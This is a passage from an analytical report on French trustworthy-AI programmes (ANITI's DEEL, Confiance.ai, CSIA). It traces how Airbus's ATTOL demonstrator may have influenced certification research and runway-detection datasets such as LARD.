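ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is one of four interdisciplinary AI institutes that France selected in 2019. Toulouse's federal university led the bid. Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, calls DEEL the "driving force" of ANITI. ANITI (2022) describes DEEL's goal as interpretable, robust, safe and certifiable AI for critical systems in aerospace and transport. In 2023, ANITI joined another alliance with Québec, on AI for aerospace that is explainable, certified, embedded and frugal in its use of resources (ANITI, 2023).

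Confiance.ai was larger and less tied to aviation. IRT SystemX, a digital engineering institute, led the programme, which had €45 million for four years, according to the press release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021). It was the technical part of a state initiative to secure and certify AI systems and make them reliable. The French government (2021) lists 13 partners: four research organisations and nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo). A January call to academic laboratories, *AMI programme scientifique confiance.ai* (2021), also names the electricity company EDF.

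Airbus's membership is therefore weak evidence of ATTOL's influence, since companies that make industrial gases, cars and warships joined on the same terms. Some of the results are unrelated to cameras. For example, IRT SystemX (2025) presents TADkit, an open-source tool that combines more than ten methods for finding anomalies in measurements over time. Air Liquide and Thales helped develop it.

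IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the founding members, still including Airbus, presented a complete method and a catalogue of software, and announced a foundation to maintain them. IRT SystemX then started a four-year successor project called CSIA (Confiance dans les Systèmes d'IA, or "trust in AI systems"). Airbus is not among the six industrial partners that IRT SystemX (2026) names. Airbus has kept a commercial link through its consultancy Airbus Protect, which offers tools for complying with AI regulation, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai, a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*.

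### The 2021 white paper

In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, DEEL's certification group (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) asked which properties a system with a learned component would need before anyone could certify it.

The 28 authors came from 11 organisations. Three worked for Airbus and two for Apsys, an Airbus subsidiary. Six, the largest group, came from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency. Others worked for the railway company SNCF, the carmaker Renault, the car supplier Continental, Safran, Thales, Scalian, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry. The companies are listed alphabetically, so Delseny's place at the head of the list doesn't show that Airbus led the work. Airbus was more prominent in the review, supplying at least seven of the 16 named reviewers. Another worked for EASA.

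The group identified seven main challenges. The table pairs an example question from each with the corresponding problem in vision-based landing.

| Challenge | Example question | Corresponding problem in landing |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How does an error rate on a dataset translate into one in service? | Estimating failures per landing from scores on images |
| Resilience | Can a system rely on several dissimilar networks? | Showing that sources of guidance fail independently |
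| Specifiability | How can engineers identify behaviour that training has added? | Turning "recognise the runway" into a full requirement |
| Data quality and representativeness | How can engineers prove that a dataset represents the ODD? | Covering enough airports, seasons and kinds of light |
| Explainability | How much explanation does certification need? | Finding out why a network misplaced a corner |
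| Robustness | How can a system detect abnormal inputs? | Recognising unfamiliar fog, snow or glare |
| Verifiability | When can testing stop? | Checking a network that is too large for a complete proof |

The match is close, but it is weak evidence of ATTOL's influence, because a pedestrian detector in a car raises all seven challenges too. Pedestrian detection is also the example Delseny and colleagues use most often. They do not name ATTOL. Their closest reference lists automated take-off and single-pilot flying among the future capabilities that machine learning could make possible. Airbus had demonstrated automated take-off over a year before publication, so its engineers may well have had ATTOL in mind.

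Delseny and colleagues also explain why a good test score is not a safety figure. A theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis limits how much higher a classifier's error rate can be in service than in training. Leaving out constants, the main term of the limit is

gap ≈ √(V / N)

where V measures the complexity of the model and N is the number of independent training examples. For V = 100,000 and a gap of 10⁻⁵, N has to be about 10¹⁵. With the five million images from Acubed's 100-airport campaign, the same formula gives a gap of about 14 percentage points, even if every image counted as independent. The group calls this approach theoretically correct but intractable in practice.

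A failure rate per image also has to be converted into a failure rate per hour. In the group's example, a car that meets one obstacle a minute and misses one in 1,000 has 0.06 failures per hour. In the countryside, where it meets one obstacle an hour, the same detector has 0.001 failures per hour. The conversion is harder for landing because consecutive camera frames are not independent.

The most useful part for landing is a comparison between the network's own error rate and the acceptable risk for the system. Delseny and colleagues argue that if the error rate is far higher, developing the network's software more strictly will not help, and something independent of the network must catch its errors. If the two are similar, both the network's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes matter. If the error rate is far lower, the existing standards are enough. Present runway detectors clearly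 have error rates far above the acceptable risk, which supports using the camera alongside other sources of position.

Some members of the group wanted to require representative data only for the final test set, which would make training data easier to collect. Delseny and colleagues describe this idea as very controversial within the group. They warn that developers might then discover weak training data late, and that the process would lose one level of checking.

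### How landing became a shared test problem

At the end of the white paper, the certification group names two use cases, collision avoidance between aircraft and the recognition of railway signals in images. Landing became prominent in DEEL's work in 2023, with the LARD dataset.

| Institution | White paper (2021) | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| IRT Saint Exupéry | 4 | 1 | 5 |
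| ONERA | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| DGA | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Thales | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Scalian | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Others | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of authors | 28 | 7 | 11 |

(Two authors of LARD 2.0 appear under two institutions each.)

LARD's first author, Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus, was already in DEEL's core team in 2021. Two of her co-authors, Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus and Claire Pagetti of ONERA, had helped to write the white paper. Some of the people who had framed the certification questions therefore also helped to create the dataset, and Airbus staff had a larger share in it than in the white paper. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge state funding through ANITI and support from DEEL. Bougacha and colleagues produced LARD 2.0 within DEEL, with funding from its members, the French state and the European Union.

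In LARD, Ducoffe and colleagues also cite Airbus's ATTOL and DragonFly demonstrators as evidence that deep learning can find a runway from a forward-facing camera. ATTOL influenced this work partly because Airbus had not released the images behind either demonstrator, so researchers, including Airbus employees, created LARD as a public substitute.

Their argument for automatic landing is closer to Acubed's than to Traverse's, because they expect that a single pilot might not manage every task during a landing.

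Other French projects have closer ties to Airbus's flights. OKTAL-SE's project with Airbus and ONERA, which set out to adapt the ATTOL experiments to night and fog, is the clearest case of research that followed from ATTOL. Sofiane Kraïem of ONERA, whose landing study cites an internal Airbus report on ATTOL, also co-wrote LARD 2.0. Estelle Chigot and colleagues at Airbus and the Toulouse aerospace schools trained detectors on real flight images that appear to come from Acubed's American campaign. If so, some of Airbus's private data reached French researchers without being publicly released.

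Methods have also moved between industries. Cyril Cappi, a railway engineer and one of SNCF's two authors on the white paper, was later the first author of a procedure for designing a dataset to fit an operational design domain. The procedure addresses the white paper's question about representative data. As Bougacha and colleagues describe it, the procedure turns constraints on the whole system into requirements for individual images, and the team demonstrated it on the landing images in LARD.

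DEEL has released software for several of the other questions:

- Puncc implements conformal prediction, the technique that Zouzou and colleagues used to enlarge runway boxes.
- Xplique collects methods for explaining a network's output.
- Oodeel flags images unlike those used in training.
- Deel-Lip builds networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes slightly.

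All four are general tools that could be justified without ATTOL. Researchers have used landing to try such methods together. In *Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* (2025), a thesis that Ducoffe co-supervised, Alya Zouzou examines robustness, explanations and conformal prediction for runway detection.

The technical design came from outside Airbus. Bougacha and colleagues say their three-stage design is "directly inspired" by Daedalean's system. Daedalean's reports with EASA and the FAA gave researchers more to build on than a video of an A350 did.

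### Other explanations for the research agenda

France already had a strong record in proving properties of critical software. In 2003 the French tool Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program was free of run-time errors, such as division by zero. Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which calculates a range that contains every value a program can produce. Delseny and colleagues discuss the same technique for neural networks. This tradition explains DEEL's interest in mathematical guarantees better than ATTOL does, since Airbus never presented the ATTOL flights as proof of anything about the software.

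Work on camera-based landing also predates ATTOL. Besides the runway-finding patent from Airbus Defence and Space, earlier work included VISION, a European project with Japan that began in 2016 and in which ONERA took part. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project aimed to improve safety near the ground by combining vision-based guidance with fault detection, and earlier research had been slow to reach industry because it lacked flight validation. ONERA therefore brought its own experience to ATTOL, which supplied the kind of test on a large aircraft that earlier research had lacked, so influence probably ran in both directions.

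Regulators had a more visible effect on the white paper. Delseny and colleagues borrow the idea of learning assurance from the 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, and some of them also belonged to the committee preparing the aviation standard ARP6983 / ED-324. Their membership gave them a reason to ask how a learned component could satisfy the rules, whether or not Airbus had flown one.

The white paper describes the needs of other industries in more detail than those of aviation. SNCF manages 15,000 trains a day and wants trains that can detect obstacles on existing track. In June 2020 a United Nations body adopted rules for cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 60 km/h, and Delseny and colleagues say this made the need for certification procedures concrete. Carmakers also wanted cameras to check welds in factories. These companies would have needed answers to nearly all the same questions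 even if ATTOL had never flown.

ATTOL probably had its largest effect on the choice of landing as a test problem, but Daedalean's reports were another possible starting point, and nobody involved has published an account of why DEEL chose landing. Airbus itself had a wider influence through its staff, reviewers and membership fees, but it also wanted certifiable AI for reasons unrelated to landing.

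### What the programmes studied and what they left out

Delseny and colleagues restricted the white paper to networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, calling this a reasonable first step towards certification. A runway detector fits that description well. It is also easier to specify than a pedestrian detector, because a runway has standard markings and four corners that a surveyor can measure. The group shows that a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", excludes people in wheelchairs, and that using "person" instead only introduces another vague word.

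A function like this lets researchers count errors, calculate guarantees and change one condition at a time. DEEL's work on uncertainty, robustness and unfamiliar inputs benefits from having a correct answer to compare with. The white paper also covers systems at every level of criticality, including the highest, while EASA's guidance and the draft industry standard still stop at Level C.

By their own account, Delseny and colleagues left out several matters that a landing system would have to face:

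- **Cybersecurity**, including attacks that corrupt the training data.
- **The conversion of a trained network for an aircraft computer**, which they recognise as a source of errors but do not study.
- **Maintenance**, which they treat only marginally. Acubed's plan to retrain its detector on images from airliners in service would depend on it.
- **The rest of the system**, which they consider only in the part on resilience.

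LARD 2.0 is even narrower because it tests only the detection step. Bougacha and colleagues leave darkness, cloud and seasonal changes to future datasets.

Later programmes cover some of the omitted topics. DEEL's second phase, which began in January 2024 and is due to last four years, includes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and work on fitting neural networks onto embedded computers. It also extends the earlier methods to text, alone or combined with images. CSIA concentrates on generative AI and hybrid AI. Some of the landing research will be hard to apply to generative systems, because there is often no single correct text to compare the output with.
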